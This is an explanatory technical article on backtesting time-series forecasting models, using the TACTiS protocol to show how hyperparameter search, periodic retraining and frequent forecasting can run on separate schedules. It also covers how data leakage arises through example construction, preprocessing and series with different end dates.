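# Backtesting forecasting models with separate schedules for tuning, retraining and forecasting

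## What a backtest is and what a forecasting model has to be given

A backtest estimates how well a forecasting model would have done if someone had used it in the past. The tester picks a past date, hides everything recorded after it, produces a forecast from the remaining data, and compares that forecast with what happened. The tester usually repeats this for other dates. Meteorologists and oceanographers call much the same procedure hindcasting. Backtesting lets a firm compare two models now instead of waiting a year to collect a year of live forecasts.

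The more closely the replay follows how the firm would have run the model, the more we can trust the answer. Running a model involves several jobs, some done daily and others rarely.

### Origins, horizons and scores

A time series is a list of measurements in time order, usually at equal intervals. Here is an invented one, a small town's electricity demand in megawatt-hours over ten days, with a heatwave on the last:

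100, 104, 98, 102, 96, 104, 98, 102, 104, 116

Suppose the local utility makes a forecast at the close of day 9. That moment is the *forecast origin*, and only information available by then may go into the forecast (forecasters call any breach of this rule leakage). The *horizon*, written h, is how far ahead the forecast reaches: h = 1 for day 10 alone, h = 3 for a forecast running to day 12. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, put the whole arrangement into one line:

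ŷ(t+h) = g(X(t), θ)

Here t is the origin, ŷ(t+h) is the forecast, X(t) is all the input available at the origin, θ stands for the numbers the model has learned, and g is the form of the model.

Origins and horizons can be more complicated in practice. *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes* (2025) follows the practice of MISO, which runs the power grid across much of the central United States, and scores the forecast made at 2 PM for the following day. The model has to forecast 33 hours ahead, but the first nine hours belong to the current day and are not scored. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that a method that does well at one horizon may do badly at another, because a one-step-ahead forecast may depend mostly on short-term movements, while trend and season may matter most 400 steps ahead.

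A *point forecast* gives a single number for each future time, and the usual score is the absolute or squared distance between that number and the outcome. A *probabilistic forecast* gives a whole distribution of possible values. One common score for it is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = E|X − x| − ½ E|X − X′|

where x is the outcome and X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast distribution. Lower is better. If the forecast puts all its weight on one number, the second term vanishes and the CRPS is just the absolute error.

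### Hyperparameters, parameters and context

Take about the simplest model the utility might use for the town:

tomorrow's demand = a + b × (today's demand) + c × (demand a week before tomorrow)

Before training, the modeller decides that the formula will be a weighted sum and that it will use demand from one day and seven days earlier, rather than two and fourteen. These settings are *hyperparameters*. Training then finds the values of a, b and c that best fit past demand, and these are the *parameters*. Suppose that training on several earlier years of data gives a = 10, b = 0.6 and c = 0.3.

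The utility still has to give the formula two recent measurements, the *context*, to get a forecast. At the close of day 9 they are 104 (day 9) and 98 (day 3), and the formula gives 101.8 for day 10. One day later they are 116 and 102, and it gives 110.2 for day 11. The forecast rises by 8.4 megawatt-hours even though a, b and c stay the same.

"Bringing the model up to date" can mean three different things. The utility can supply the latest measurements and leave the parameters alone, which is a *context update*. It can estimate a, b and c again on newer data, which is *retraining*. Or it can choose again which days the formula should use, which is *re-tuning* and requires training and comparing several candidate models. The older forecasting literature calls a context update "updating" and retraining "recalibration".

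The same division holds in much larger models. *Deep Learning based Forecasting* (2023) describes the demand model of the online fashion retailer Zalando. It is a transformer, a neural network whose layers learn how much weight to give each part of the input. The number of layers, six in each half of the network, is a hyperparameter. The parameters are the roughly 53 million numbers learned in training. The context for an article includes a full year of its recent demand and price history.

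The measurements in the context change with every forecast, but the length of the context is a hyperparameter. *Interpretable Kolmogorov-Arnold Network with Feature-Isolated Temporal Attention Mechanism for Electricity Load Forecasting* (2026) uses seven days of history to forecast three days of demand, because seven days cover the difference between weekdays and weekends. Drouin, Marcotte and Chapados instead chose the length by hyperparameter search in *TACTiS* (2022), which presents a transformer for probabilistic forecasts of many series at once. They tried histories of one, two and three times the horizon. For hourly electricity data with a 24-hour horizon, the search selected three times the horizon, or 72 hours.

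### One series or many

A utility rarely has only one series. *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026) works with 38 houses, and a modeller could apply the formula above to them in two obvious ways. A *local* model has a separate a, b and c for each house, estimated from that house's history. A *global* model has one set of parameters, estimated from all 38 histories together. To forecast a particular house's demand, the global model takes only that house's recent demand as context. As *Criteria for Classifying Forecasting Methods* (Januschowski, Gasthaus and colleagues, 2022) stresses, "global" describes how the modeller estimates the parameters. It does not imply that the forecast for one house depends on another house's demand.

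*Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series* (2020) shows that a global model, fitted to all the houses together, is as general as a separate model for each house, even when the houses differ. Global models can also be more complex because they generalise better. A large collection of related series can support millions of parameters, while a single short history supports only a handful.

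This matters for backtesting because it changes how models are trained. Popular software for local models has no separate training step and estimates the parameters afresh every time it makes a forecast. One such program chooses among several exponential smoothing models (weighted averages that favour recent data). Januschowski and colleagues found that it took about 30 milliseconds per series to choose a model, estimate its parameters and forecast. A global neural network on the same retail data took about an hour to train, and then around 100 milliseconds per series to forecast. The user therefore has to decide how often to retrain the global model, but not the local ones.

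### Why one origin misleads

The simplest backtest, called *fixed-origin evaluation*, splits the series once, training on the data up to a single origin and testing on the data after it. Suppose the utility compares two crude methods, averaging the last four days and repeating the last value, with the origin at the close of day 9. The four-day average gives a forecast of 102, and repeating the last value gives 104. Demand turns out to be 116, so repeating the last value has the smaller error, 12 against 14.

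It wins because of the heatwave. The average was always going to sit near 100, and on the one day of the test demand shot upwards from a day that was already a little high. *Rolling-origin evaluation* repeats the comparison from a series of origins, moving forward by a fixed step each time. With a step of one day and a horizon of one day, the town's ten numbers allow six origins:

| Origin | Demand next day | Four-day average | Error | Last value | Error |
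|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 4 | 96 | 101 | 5 | 102 | 6 |
| Day 5 | 104 | 100 | 4 | 96 | 8 |
| Day 6 | 98 | 100 | 2 | 104 | 6 |
| Day 7 | 102 | 100 | 2 | 98 | 4 |
| Day 8 | 104 | 100 | 4 | 102 | 2 |
| Day 9 | 116 | 102 | 14 | 104 | 12 |
| Mean error | | | 5.2 | | 6.3 |

Now the four-day average comes out ahead, and it is the better method from four of the six origins.

Six origins are still very few. If day 10 had been the start of a lasting change, such as a factory opening, and demand had stayed at 116 on day 11, a seventh origin would have added an error of 11 to the four-day average and nothing to the last value. The totals would then be 42 for the four-day average and 38 for the last value, reversing the ranking again. *Rolling Origin* (Svetunkov, 2025), a guide to a forecasting package for the R programming language, gives these two hazards, outliers and level shifts, as the reason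 for not relying on one origin. Using more origins reduces the influence of a single unusual day, but the utility still wouldn't know whether the change in demand was permanent.

The standard account of this is Tashman's *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy* (2000), though descriptions of the rolling origin go back at least to the early 1970s. According to Hewamalage and colleagues, Tashman objects to a single origin because it yields only one forecast at each distance ahead for a given series, and because the resulting error may reflect one phase of business, such as the Christmas season, rather than the method. For individual series, Tashman recommends using rolling origins and several test periods, and recalibrating the model's coefficients along the way.

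The position and spacing of the forecast origins affect what a backtest measures. Svetunkov's example has 25 observations and three-step forecasts from eight origins. If the origins run from observation 15 to 22, all three steps of every forecast can be compared with observed values. If they run from 17 to 24, the model gets two more observations before the first forecast, but the last two forecasts extend past the end of the data, leaving eight one-step errors, seven two-step errors and six three-step errors. The study of 38 houses uses 48 origins seven days apart, each with a 30-day horizon, which gives 54,720 daily forecasts per model. But all 48 origins fall on a Sunday, so its next-day scores cover only Mondays.

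### How much of the past to train on

As the origin moves forward, more history becomes available for training, and the tester has to decide whether to keep the old data. An *expanding window* keeps everything up to the training cut-off. A *sliding window* has a fixed length, so it drops the oldest observations as new ones arrive.

Suppose demand at the factory jumps to 116 on day 10 and stays there, and the model simply averages its training data. By the close of day 13, a four-day sliding window contains only days at the new level, so the model forecasts 116. An expanding window still contains the nine days before the jump, so the model forecasts about 105.5. Without the jump, the expanding window would have had the advantage, because an average of thirteen noisy days is steadier than an average of four.

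Most practitioners prefer the expanding window, according to *The cost of ensembling* (2025), especially when series are short. Hewamalage and colleagues see a possible case for sliding windows with machine-learning models that use only recent lags and have no other information about time. *Greykite* (2022), which describes LinkedIn's forecasting software, recommends whichever window best mimics the setting in which the model will run. That seems the right way to decide, and the same reasoning applies to many other choices in a backtest.

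### What should the backtest repeat?

Textbook rolling-origin evaluation retrains the model every time the origin moves, which is how *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) describes the procedure. This is realistic for some users. Forecasters of day-ahead electricity prices often retrain every day, and *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (2020) concludes that testing such a model properly over one year requires estimating it 365 times.

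Other users can't retrain this often. *Peak-Aware Short-Term Load Forecasting Across Distribution Grid Aggregation Levels* (2026) also makes next-day forecasts, but rules out retraining daily for every series as computationally infeasible at its scale. Zalando's model takes about 45 hours to train, so it can't be retrained every day on the same machine. Januschowski and colleagues give the example of a firm that retrains a global model once a month and uses it every day. These examples cover only retraining with hyperparameters that are already chosen. Searching for new hyperparameters takes many training runs, so a firm that forecasts daily will not search daily, and probably not monthly either.

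A backtest that repeats every step at every origin therefore measures a routine the firm will never follow. One that trains once and then forecasts for a year measures another routine, in which the model is never updated. To find out how its own routine would have performed, the firm has to decide which of these steps the backtest should repeat, and how often.

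## The three schedules: search once, retrain periodically, forecast often

An appendix to *TACTiS* describes a backtest that Drouin, Marcotte and Chapados designed to resemble real use while comparing their new model with five others. They assume that a team would search seldom, retrain periodically and forecast whenever it needed to, since each step takes fewer resources than the one before. The backtest therefore has one search, several retrainings, and usually several forecasts after each retraining.

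### Notation and data rule

The team retrains at nB moments, the *training cut-offs* τ1, τ2, ..., τnB. It uses the model trained at τi to forecast from nF origins, the *forecasting timestamps* τi1, τi2, ..., τinF. The first forecast comes at the moment of retraining, so τi1 = τi. One retraining and its forecasts form a *round*.

The search may use only data from before τ1, and the i-th model may train only on data from before τi. At each forecasting timestamp, the model receives the latest observations as context.

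In the paper's electricity data, every training cut-off is a Monday at midnight. On the first Monday, the team trains the model on everything recorded so far and forecasts the next 24 hours. At midnight on Tuesday, it gives the same model Monday's actual demand and forecasts Tuesday. It repeats this daily through Sunday without changing the parameters. The following Monday, it trains the model again with an extra week of data.

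### The procedure as three nested loops

Drouin and colleagues search only once, but a longer backtest might repeat the search, so the version below allows for that. Here λ stands for the hyperparameters and θi for the parameters learned at τi.

```
1  for each search date s:                        (in TACTiS only one, s = τ1)
2      λ  = best hyperparameters found with data before s
3      for each training cut-off τi from s until the next search date:
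4          θi = parameters learned with λ from data before τi
5          for each forecasting timestamp τij, starting with τi1 = τi:
6              forecast the next h steps from λ, θi and the latest observations
7              store the forecast
8  compare the stored forecasts with the outcomes and average the scores
```

| Step | Inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Data before τ1, settings to try | Hyperparameters λ, length of training |
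| Retraining at τi | Data before τi, λ, length of training | Parameters θi |
| Forecast at τij | Latest observations before τij, λ, θi | Forecast distribution for the next h steps |

The table includes the length of training because a neural network learns gradually, and someone has to decide when to stop. Drouin and colleagues measure training in epochs of 1,600 samples drawn at random from the training data. During the search, they hold out the last stretch of data before τ1 and use it to score the model after each epoch. They stop training after 20 epochs without a better score (early stopping), or else after 200 epochs or three days.

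Retraining holds out no data, so the model can learn from the newest observations, right up to τi, but there is no validation score to show when to stop. Instead, the model trains for the largest number of epochs that any run with the winning hyperparameters took during the search. The drawback is that the length of training, like the hyperparameters, depends on a decision made before τ1.

The first round still needs its own training run, because the search trained the winning configuration without the stretch of data that Drouin and colleagues held back for scoring. Six cut-offs therefore require six trainings after the search rather than five.

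Forecast errors never change the hyperparameters or trigger an early retraining. The observations are used again, however. Tuesday's actual demand is first compared with the forecast, and by the following Monday it is part of the training data.

### Two departures from the plan

Drouin and colleagues made an exception for their own model, TACTiS. In experiments on small datasets, they had noticed that it improves quickly, stalls for many epochs, and then improves again, so a stopping rule could easily end training during the stall. When they retrained TACTiS for the backtest, they therefore dropped the epoch limit and kept only the three-day limit. This made little difference on four of the datasets. On FRED-MD, the smallest, training ran for about 7,000 epochs, while candidates in the search were limited to 200.

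They also overrode one result of the search. The search had covered only widths of 8, 16 and 24 for a certain layer of the network, but they set the width to 48 for every dataset because the small experiments suggested that the layer had to be wide enough for the model to get past the stall. The data for those experiments included subsets of the benchmark data, and they do not say in the appendix whether those subsets ended before τ1. If the subsets didn't, some information from the test period may have influenced the choice. Either way, the backtested TACTiS is not quite the model that a single search before τ1 would have produced.

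Auto-ARIMA, one of the competing methods, doesn't fit the three schedules. It is a program for ARIMA models, which predict a series from its own past values and past errors. Like the exponential smoothing program mentioned earlier, it chooses the form of the model anew each time it fits a series. It therefore updates its hyperparameters whenever it updates its parameters, while the neural networks keep the same hyperparameters for the whole backtest. Drouin and colleagues allow the program up to 30 minutes per series, so fitting all 321 electricity series once could take up to 160 hours of computing.

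### The settings for five datasets

The five datasets come from the public Monash Time Series Forecasting Repository. They cover electricity, road traffic, solar power, air quality (the KDD Cup data) and economic indicators (FRED-MD). Each has six training cut-offs. The number of forecasts per round is the time between retrainings divided by the time between forecasts. For electricity, that is 168 hours divided by 24 hours, or 7.

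| Dataset | Series | Retraining | Forecasts | Forecasts per round | Forecast dates in six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 321 | Weekly | Every 24 hours | 7 | 42 |
| Traffic | 862 | Weekly | Every 24 hours | 7 | 42 |
| Solar | 137 | Weekly | Every 12 hours | 14 | 84 |
| KDD Cup | 270 | Every two weeks | Every 48 hours | 7 | 42 |
| FRED-MD | 107 | Yearly | Once per retraining | 1 | 6 |

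Drouin and colleagues put the last cut-off, τ6, as late as possible while leaving enough data for "the full prediction range". The totals in the table include a complete sixth round, assuming there is enough data for one.

In every dataset, the time between forecasts equals the horizon. Each electricity forecast covers 24 hours and the next one starts where it ends, so the 42 forecasts cover every hour of six weeks exactly once. A utility that wanted to issue a new 24-hour forecast every hour could test that routine by setting nF to 168 and leaving the other two schedules unchanged.

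For solar, Drouin and colleagues forecast 72 steps, or 12 hours, at a time. A full day at ten-minute intervals would have been 144 steps, which required too much computation with the transformer models. The shorter horizon is why solar has twice as many forecasts per round.

FRED-MD is a weak example of using three separate schedules. The model makes one twelve-month forecast every January and retrains before the next, so it never forecasts with old parameters. This is an ordinary rolling-origin evaluation with a single hyperparameter search at the start.

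FRED-MD tests the decision to search only once much more severely than the electricity backtest does. Its last retraining comes five years after τ1 but uses hyperparameters chosen from data that ended before τ1. In the electricity backtest that gap is only five weeks, and the six consecutive weeks it covers cannot include both a summer and a winter. A good electricity result therefore gives little reason to believe that the hyperparameters would still work well after a year.

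Another drawback of the weekly calendar is that it ties the model's age to the day of the week. Monday's electricity forecast always comes from a newly trained model, and Sunday's from one that is six days old. If Sunday's errors were larger, nobody could tell from this backtest whether the cause was the model's age or Sundays being harder to predict. Moving some of the cut-offs to other weekdays would help separate the two effects.

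The paper gives no reason for retraining weekly instead of daily or monthly. *The cost of ensembling*, a study of retail forecasting, offers some support for the choice. It defines r as the number of new observations between retrainings and uses r = 7 as the practical benchmark for daily data, because firms seldom update their models every day. In the same notation, the TACTiS schedule has r = 168 for hourly electricity, 1,008 for ten-minute solar data and 12 for monthly FRED-MD. The notation is useful for comparing experiments, but readers can miss that 168 and 1,008 both mean a week.

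### What the backtest costs

The computing cost of the whole procedure is

total cost = (searches × cost of a search) + (retrainings × cost of a training) + (forecasts × cost of a forecast)

For each neural network and each dataset, Drouin and colleagues draw 50 hyperparameter configurations at random and train each of them five times, because some configurations give very uneven results from one run to the next. One search therefore takes 50 × 5 = 250 trainings. For one model on the electricity data, the backtest then needs:

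- 250 trainings in the search
- 6 retrainings
- forecasts at 42 dates

The search accounts for 250 of the 256 trainings, or about 98 per cent. Repeating it at all six cut-offs would raise the total to 1,506.

This count assumes one training run per cut-off. The paper does not state this explicitly, but it refers to "the i-th model" in the singular and mentions five runs only for the search. If each cut-off also used five runs, there would be 30 retrainings instead of 6, and the search would still account for 89 per cent of the total.

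The number of trainings is only a rough measure of computation, since one training may take much longer than another. With the three-day limit on each training, the search could take up to 750 machine-days, though early stopping would end many runs sooner. Six retrainings of TACTiS would take at most 18 machine-days. Across four neural networks and five datasets, the full benchmark requires 5,000 trainings for the searches and 120 for the retrainings.

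The search accounts for such a large share of the trainings partly because the backtest is short. If a utility followed the electricity schedule for a year and searched once, it would run 250 trainings for the search and 52 for the weekly updates, and the search's share would fall to 83 per cent. That is still most of the trainings, so the argument for searching infrequently also applies outside the experiment.

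Forecasting takes less compute than searching or retraining, but it can still take a lot. TACTiS trains on random groups of 20 series at a time, but to forecast it has to process all 321 electricity series together and draw many possible futures to build up a distribution. Drouin and colleagues identify this sampling phase as the part of their model that most needs to become more efficient. The search also involves a lot of forecasting, because each of its 250 trained models has to forecast the held-back data 100 times before it can be scored.

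### What later papers kept and changed

Ashok, Marcotte and colleagues (2023) revised the model in *TACTiS-2*. They say they follow the earlier paper's protocol, which they describe as rolling-window evaluation combined with periodic retraining. They use the same five datasets and horizons but change how two of the three steps work.

Ashok and colleagues bring back early stopping at each retraining, so they again need recent data to score the model on. They hold out the last seven horizons before the cut-off, or a single horizon for FRED-MD. For electricity, this is a full week. The model doesn't train on that week, but the week still influences it indirectly because the scores determine which epoch's parameters are kept. When the model makes Sunday's forecast, its newest training data are therefore thirteen days old, compared with six in the original protocol, even though both papers retrain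 every Monday.

Ashok and colleagues also change the search. They run Optuna, a program that automates hyperparameter searches, for six days with 50 training runs in parallel. This fixes the first term of the cost formula at 300 machine-days for each model and dataset, however many configurations Optuna tries. The earlier search chose hyperparameters by the CRPS-Sum, which is the CRPS of the total over all series. The new one uses the negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the model gave the actual outcome a higher probability density.

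Ashok and colleagues took the five older competitors' scores from the 2022 paper instead of rerunning those models under the new rules. Reusing the scores is possible only because the test dates are the same, and it means that the table compares models that had different searches and stopping rules. They note that the earlier search optimised CRPS-Sum directly, which should favour the older models on that score.

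The figures for the original TACTiS look reused too. Ashok and colleagues describe a new search for it, yet its CRPS-Sum results match the 2022 values to the third decimal on all five datasets, including the standard errors. On electricity, TACTiS-2 scores 0.020 and TACTiS 0.021. A difference that small could easily come from the change in protocol or from chance. The log-likelihood is stronger evidence for TACTiS-2, which does better on that measure on every dataset, by a wide margin on most.

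Ashok and colleagues reduced the protocol to a single backtest timestamp for a side experiment on irregularly spaced data. That may be enough to show that a model can handle such data at all, but it loses the protection of several rounds.

Recent work in finance uses similar divisions with quite different intervals. *Information Flow and Market Risk* (2026), a study of stock-market volatility, reserves the first 252 observations for choosing settings. It then splits the test period into five blocks, refits each model once before each block, and updates the model's inputs daily within the block. For Apple's shares, the first block runs from June 2002 to July 2006, so the model learns from 316 observations and then forecasts for four years without retraining. A trading desk would be unlikely to choose this interval, which results from dividing a long history into five blocks.

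A backtest can also give each model its own retraining schedule. *Risk-Sensitive Specialist Routing for Volatility Forecasting* (2026) retrains three models, including a neural network, every 21 trading days and re-estimates two classical volatility models at every forecast date. All five forecast the next day's volatility from a window of 504 trading days. Separate schedules seem sensible if a firm would run the models that way, but the comparison then measures each model together with its schedule.

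The outermost loop does repeat in *Agentic Empirical Asset Pricing* (2026), which tests a system that uses language models to discover factors, or signals for explaining stock returns. The system searches for factors afresh every 12 months and refits only the part that combines them every 4 months. Because 12 is a multiple of 4, every discovery date is also a refitting date. The system can also recheck existing factors on newer data without calling the language models. The paper's main comparison between systems doesn't use this option, because rechecking old factors can't show whether looking for new ones is worthwhile.

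*Smart Predict--then--Optimize Paradigm for Portfolio Optimization in Real Markets* (2026) uses the same schedule for all three steps, with a new search, a new training and a new forecast every month. For hourly electricity data, *Unified Training of Universal Time Series Forecasting Transformers* (2024) splits the data into training, validation and test sets only once, then makes seven consecutive 24-hour forecasts. In the notation of TACTiS, this is a single round, with nB = 1 and nF = 7.

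## Which data each step may see

Under the TACTiS rule, each step may use only data from before its own cut-off. The rule is easy to break by accident, mostly because the timestamps in a dataset usually show when something happened, not when anyone could have known about it. Leakage is also a problem outside forecasting, and Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) linked it to a reproducibility crisis across the sciences that use machine learning.

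### The ordering rules

Let t be the moment at which a measurement is complete, so that demand for the hour from 11 PM to midnight has t = midnight. Assume for now that the utility receives each measurement at once. The rules are then:

```
search:                               t ≤ τ1
training in round i:                  t ≤ τi
context for the forecast at τij:      t ≤ τij
targets of the forecast at τij:       τij < t ≤ τij + h
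```

"Before τi" in the TACTiS rule means the same thing. The last hour included is the one that ends at midnight.

Suppose the utility runs its search on Monday 3 June, retrains every Monday and forecasts one day ahead. The forecast it makes at the start of Wednesday 12 June belongs to the second round, and its ingredients have different ages:

| Ingredient | Latest data it may depend on |
|---|---|
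| Hyperparameters | Sunday 2 June |
| Parameters | Sunday 9 June |
| Context | Tuesday 11 June |
| Target | Wednesday 12 June (for scoring only) |

The limits on context and targets ensure that each prediction is a forecast. The training limit is τi because the same parameters are used for the whole round, starting with the forecast at τi. If the team trained the second model on data through Tuesday 11 June, its forecasts for Monday and Tuesday would come from a model already trained on those days. The hyperparameters are used in every round, so the search can't use data from after the first forecast. A search over the whole dataset would tend to pick settings that happen to suit the test weeks.

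The four inequalities combine a rule against leakage with the limits of a fixed schedule. To avoid leakage, everything that shapes a forecast must have been available at its origin. Under that rule alone, on 12 June the utility could train a new model on Tuesday's data and use it that same day, but it retrains on Mondays. It could also run a second search on 10 June with data up to that date, as long as it used the new settings only for forecasts from then on.

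### Using the same data twice

In much of machine learning, researchers never train on the test set. In this backtest, demand on Tuesday 4 June is a test target in the first round and training data in the second. This is legitimate because the team stored its forecast for 4 June before any model trained on the outcome, and later training can't change the stored forecast. A real utility would also train on days it had already forecast, so permanently excluding them from the backtest would leave its models trained on older data than the real ones.

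A problem arises if the modeller looks at the June scores, changes the network and reruns the backtest from 3 June. The new June forecasts then depend on June's outcomes through her decision, even though each run obeys all four inequalities.

Retraining may also use the search's validation data. For electricity, these cover the last week before τ1, so the first retraining can include them, and leaving out the newest week would only make the model worse. But the team shouldn't report the winning configuration's validation score as an estimate of its accuracy. The team used that score to pick the best of 50 configurations, so some of the winner's advantage is probably luck.

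### Training examples that end too late

A forecasting model learns from examples. Each one pairs the inputs available at some past origin s with the h steps that followed. The team can use an example at τi only if the last of those steps had been measured and reported by then. If reports take a time d to arrive, the condition is

s + h + d ≤ τi

With a 7-day horizon and a 2-day reporting delay, the last usable example starts nine days before the cut-off. If the cut-off is the start of Monday 10 June, that example starts at the beginning of Saturday 1 June. Its targets run through Friday 7 June, and Friday's figure arrives at the end of Sunday. An example starting a day later would need the figure for 8 June, which doesn't arrive until the end of Monday.

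Modellers usually break this rule by first arranging the history as a table, with one row per origin and the outcomes in the last columns, and then keeping every row dated before the cut-off. This keeps the row for Sunday 9 June, whose outcomes cover 9 to 15 June. Six of those seven days lie in the test period, so the model trains on outcomes that will be used to test it. Cutting the series before building the examples prevents this, provided the cut also allows for the reporting delay. Drouin and colleagues cut the series first and draw only complete windows from the training data.

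The delay also affects the context. With a 2-day delay, the utility knows demand only through Sunday when it forecasts at the start of Wednesday, so it has to forecast three days beyond its last measurement instead of one. A backtest that supplies Tuesday's demand as context tests an easier task than the utility's.

Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, trained a small recurrent neural network on 1,462 days of temperature records. They compared its root mean squared error when they wrongly built the examples before splitting the data and when they split the data first. With a single split into earlier training data and later test data, building the examples first changed the error by between −2.5 and +2.6 per cent, which looks like noise. In ten-fold cross-validation, each tenth of the data serves once as the test set while the model trains on the other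 nine. With this method, building the examples first reduced the apparent error at the longest lead they tried from 2.89 to 2.30 degrees, or by 20.5 per cent.

The small effect is expected, since few examples straddle a single boundary. The large one is harder to interpret. Even in the version that Albelali and Ahmed call clean, nine of the ten folds have training data from after the test block, so a live forecaster could not have obtained an error of either 2.89 or 2.30. Each fold also holds about 146 days while the inputs span only ten, and a fall of a fifth seems large for the few examples near the edges to explain. The study is a good reason to split first, but it doesn't justify expecting a 20 per cent difference on other data.

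The remedy is also stricter than a backtest needs. It builds examples separately within each part, so no test example can take its inputs from the training period. A live forecaster uses such earlier data every Monday, when Sunday's demand is part of the context. Test examples may use inputs from before the cut-off, as long as no training example's targets extend past it.

### Gaps, purging and embargoes

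The nine days in the example above are the gap between the last training origin and the cut-off. The data rules require no other gap in a backtest that only moves forward in time. Financial modellers often need more protection because they use forms of cross-validation that train on data from before and after the test block. In 2017 Marcos López de Prado developed a version of cross-validation with two safeguards, purging and embargoes.

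*Purging* removes training examples whose outcomes overlap in time with the test outcomes. Suppose there is one origin per day, each outcome covers the following seven days, and the test block consists of origins 101 to 120. The test outcomes then cover days 102 to 127. Purging removes training origins 95 to 100, whose outcomes end on or after day 102, and origins 121 to 126, whose outcomes begin on or before day 127.

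An *embargo* removes more training examples after the test block. In a dataset of 1,000 observations, a 5 per cent embargo drops the 50 observations that follow each test block. One reason to do this is that markets may take time to react, so events in the test period still affect later prices. Later examples also contain test outcomes among their inputs. For instance, a training example from day 130 with four weeks of context uses data from days 103 to 130, which covers nearly the whole test period.

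The TACTiS design needs no embargo, because no round trains on data from after its own forecasts. Purging only requires the inequality for s given above. An extra safety gap before each cut-off would be harmful, because it would remove recent data that the utility would have had. A team may still need purging and an embargo inside the search if it cross-validates there without keeping the blocks in time order.

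The TACTiS protocol leaves out another kind of gap, the time that training takes. It makes the first forecast of each round at τi with a model trained on data up to τi, as if training were instant. If training ran to the three-day limit, a utility that started at midnight on Monday would have to use the previous week's model until Thursday. The delay hardly matters for a model that trains in a few minutes, but Zalando's takes about 45 hours, which would affect the first two daily forecasts after every retraining. Such a backtest leaks no data, but some of its forecasts come from a model that would not have existed yet. The fix is to treat τi as the day the model enters service and end its training data earlier by the time that training takes.

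### Preprocessing fitted on the whole series

Before training, modellers usually rescale the data, fill in missing values and choose which inputs to keep. Each of these steps can learn from the data. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026), a study of classification on ordinary tables, calls a pipeline leakage-safe if it builds every learned transformation from the training data and applies it unchanged to the test data. A backtest needs to follow the same rule, but the modeller must also decide which cut-off applies.

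Suppose the modeller rescales the small town's demand in a common way, by mapping the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1. At the close of day 9, the lowest value so far is 96 and the highest is 104, so day 9's demand of 104 becomes 1. If the modeller computes the scale from all ten days, the highest value is the heatwave's 116, and the same 104 becomes 0.4. The highest demand so far then sits less than halfway up the scale, which reveals that a much higher day is coming.

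Filling gaps can leak future data into a forecast. Suppose the reading for day 9 is missing and the modeller draws a straight line between day 8's reading, 102, and day 10's, 116. The filled-in value, 109, includes half of the rise from day 10's heatwave, so a forecast made on day 9 would use data that was not yet available. Repeating day 8's value would have been safe because it uses only past data.

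Leakage is harder to notice when it happens through the choice of inputs. If the utility has readings from fifty weather stations and keeps the three that best match demand over the whole record, it has used the test weeks to choose them. With that many candidates, a few will match the test weeks by chance, and the backtest will make the model look more accurate than it is.

The data cut-off for each step depends on when the firm would carry it out. If the firm chooses inputs during the search, it may use data up to τ1. It can recompute scaling constants at each retraining, using data up to τi, and fill gaps in the context with anything known by τij. Drouin and colleagues standardise each sample with the mean and variance of its own observed history, so their model needs no scaling constants from other data.

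Some transformations, such as taking logarithms or subtracting the previous month's value, use no later data, so the modeller can safely apply them at any stage. Seasonal adjustment often uses later data, because the usual methods estimate a month's seasonal pattern partly from the years that follow it. In that case, the modeller has to repeat the adjustment at each cut-off.

### Series that end on different dates

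A global model, trained on many series at once, can leak test-period information in a way that a local model, trained on one series, can't. Many benchmarks hold out the last h observations of every series, which is fine if all the series end on the same day. But if one series ends in March and another in December, the training data of the second covers the test period of the first, and the model can learn about March from the second series.

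This happened in the M4 competition, which asked entrants to forecast 100,000 series without telling them the dates. In *Correlated daily time series and forecasting in the M4 competition*, Ingel, Shahroudi and colleagues (2020) describe their entry for the 4,227 daily series, each of which needed a 14-day forecast. They took the last 14 days of a series and searched the whole collection for a 14-day stretch that had a correlation of at least 0.9999 with them. If they found one, they rescaled the 14 days after it and used those as the forecast. In their corrected version of the method, this worked for 518 series, with about a tenth of the error from repeating the last value.

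When the organisers later published the dates, Ingel and colleagues found that 26 per cent of these forecasts had copied data from the future. When they allowed only matches from the past, the score for all daily series rose from 0.903 to 0.917, on a scale where repeating the last value scores 1 and lower is better. Without any matching, it was 0.995. So only about 15 per cent of the gain came from future data. The rest is also suspicious, because real series rarely repeat each other almost perfectly months or years apart. The team suspects that the original databases contain duplicated stretches, rearranged segments and wrong start dates.

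A model can benefit from test-period data without copying it. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth et al., 2025) describes an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz (2024) on public transport in Madrid. Rodrigo and Ortiz trained one model on bus, road and train traffic up to the start of the test period and another on the same series through the end of that period. Both models then had to forecast metro ridership without having seen any metro data in training.

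Meyer and colleagues ran a similar test on the stock market crash of early 2020. They trained a small transformer on 484 series, including seven stock indices such as Germany's DAX and Japan's Nikkei. They then used it to forecast the American S&P 500, which they had left out of the training data. In one version the data for the seven indices stopped in December 2019, and in the other it continued through 2020.

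| Test series | What the leaky version also used | Error without it | Error with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid metro, 2024 | Other transport during the test period | 439 | 248 |
| S&P 500, to 1 May 2020 | Seven other indices during 2020 | 217 | 190 |
| M4 daily series | Matching stretches from later dates | 0.917 | 0.903 |

The first two rows give mean absolute errors and the third gives the M4 score, so the differences can be compared only as proportions, which are falls of 43, 12 and 1.5 per cent. Madrid is close to a worst case, because nearly all the training series move with the metro. The stock market test is a better guide to large mixed collections. Only about 1,600 of its 205,000 training observations came from the extra period, and the leaky version still did better in eight of ten runs. After 1 May the two versions were nearly level, at 108.7 and 108.3, which suggests that the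 leaky one had learned the shape of the crash rather than how to forecast better in general. However, each version had its own hyperparameter search, and the leaky version's search used data from late 2020, so the 12 per cent includes any effect of leakage through tuning.

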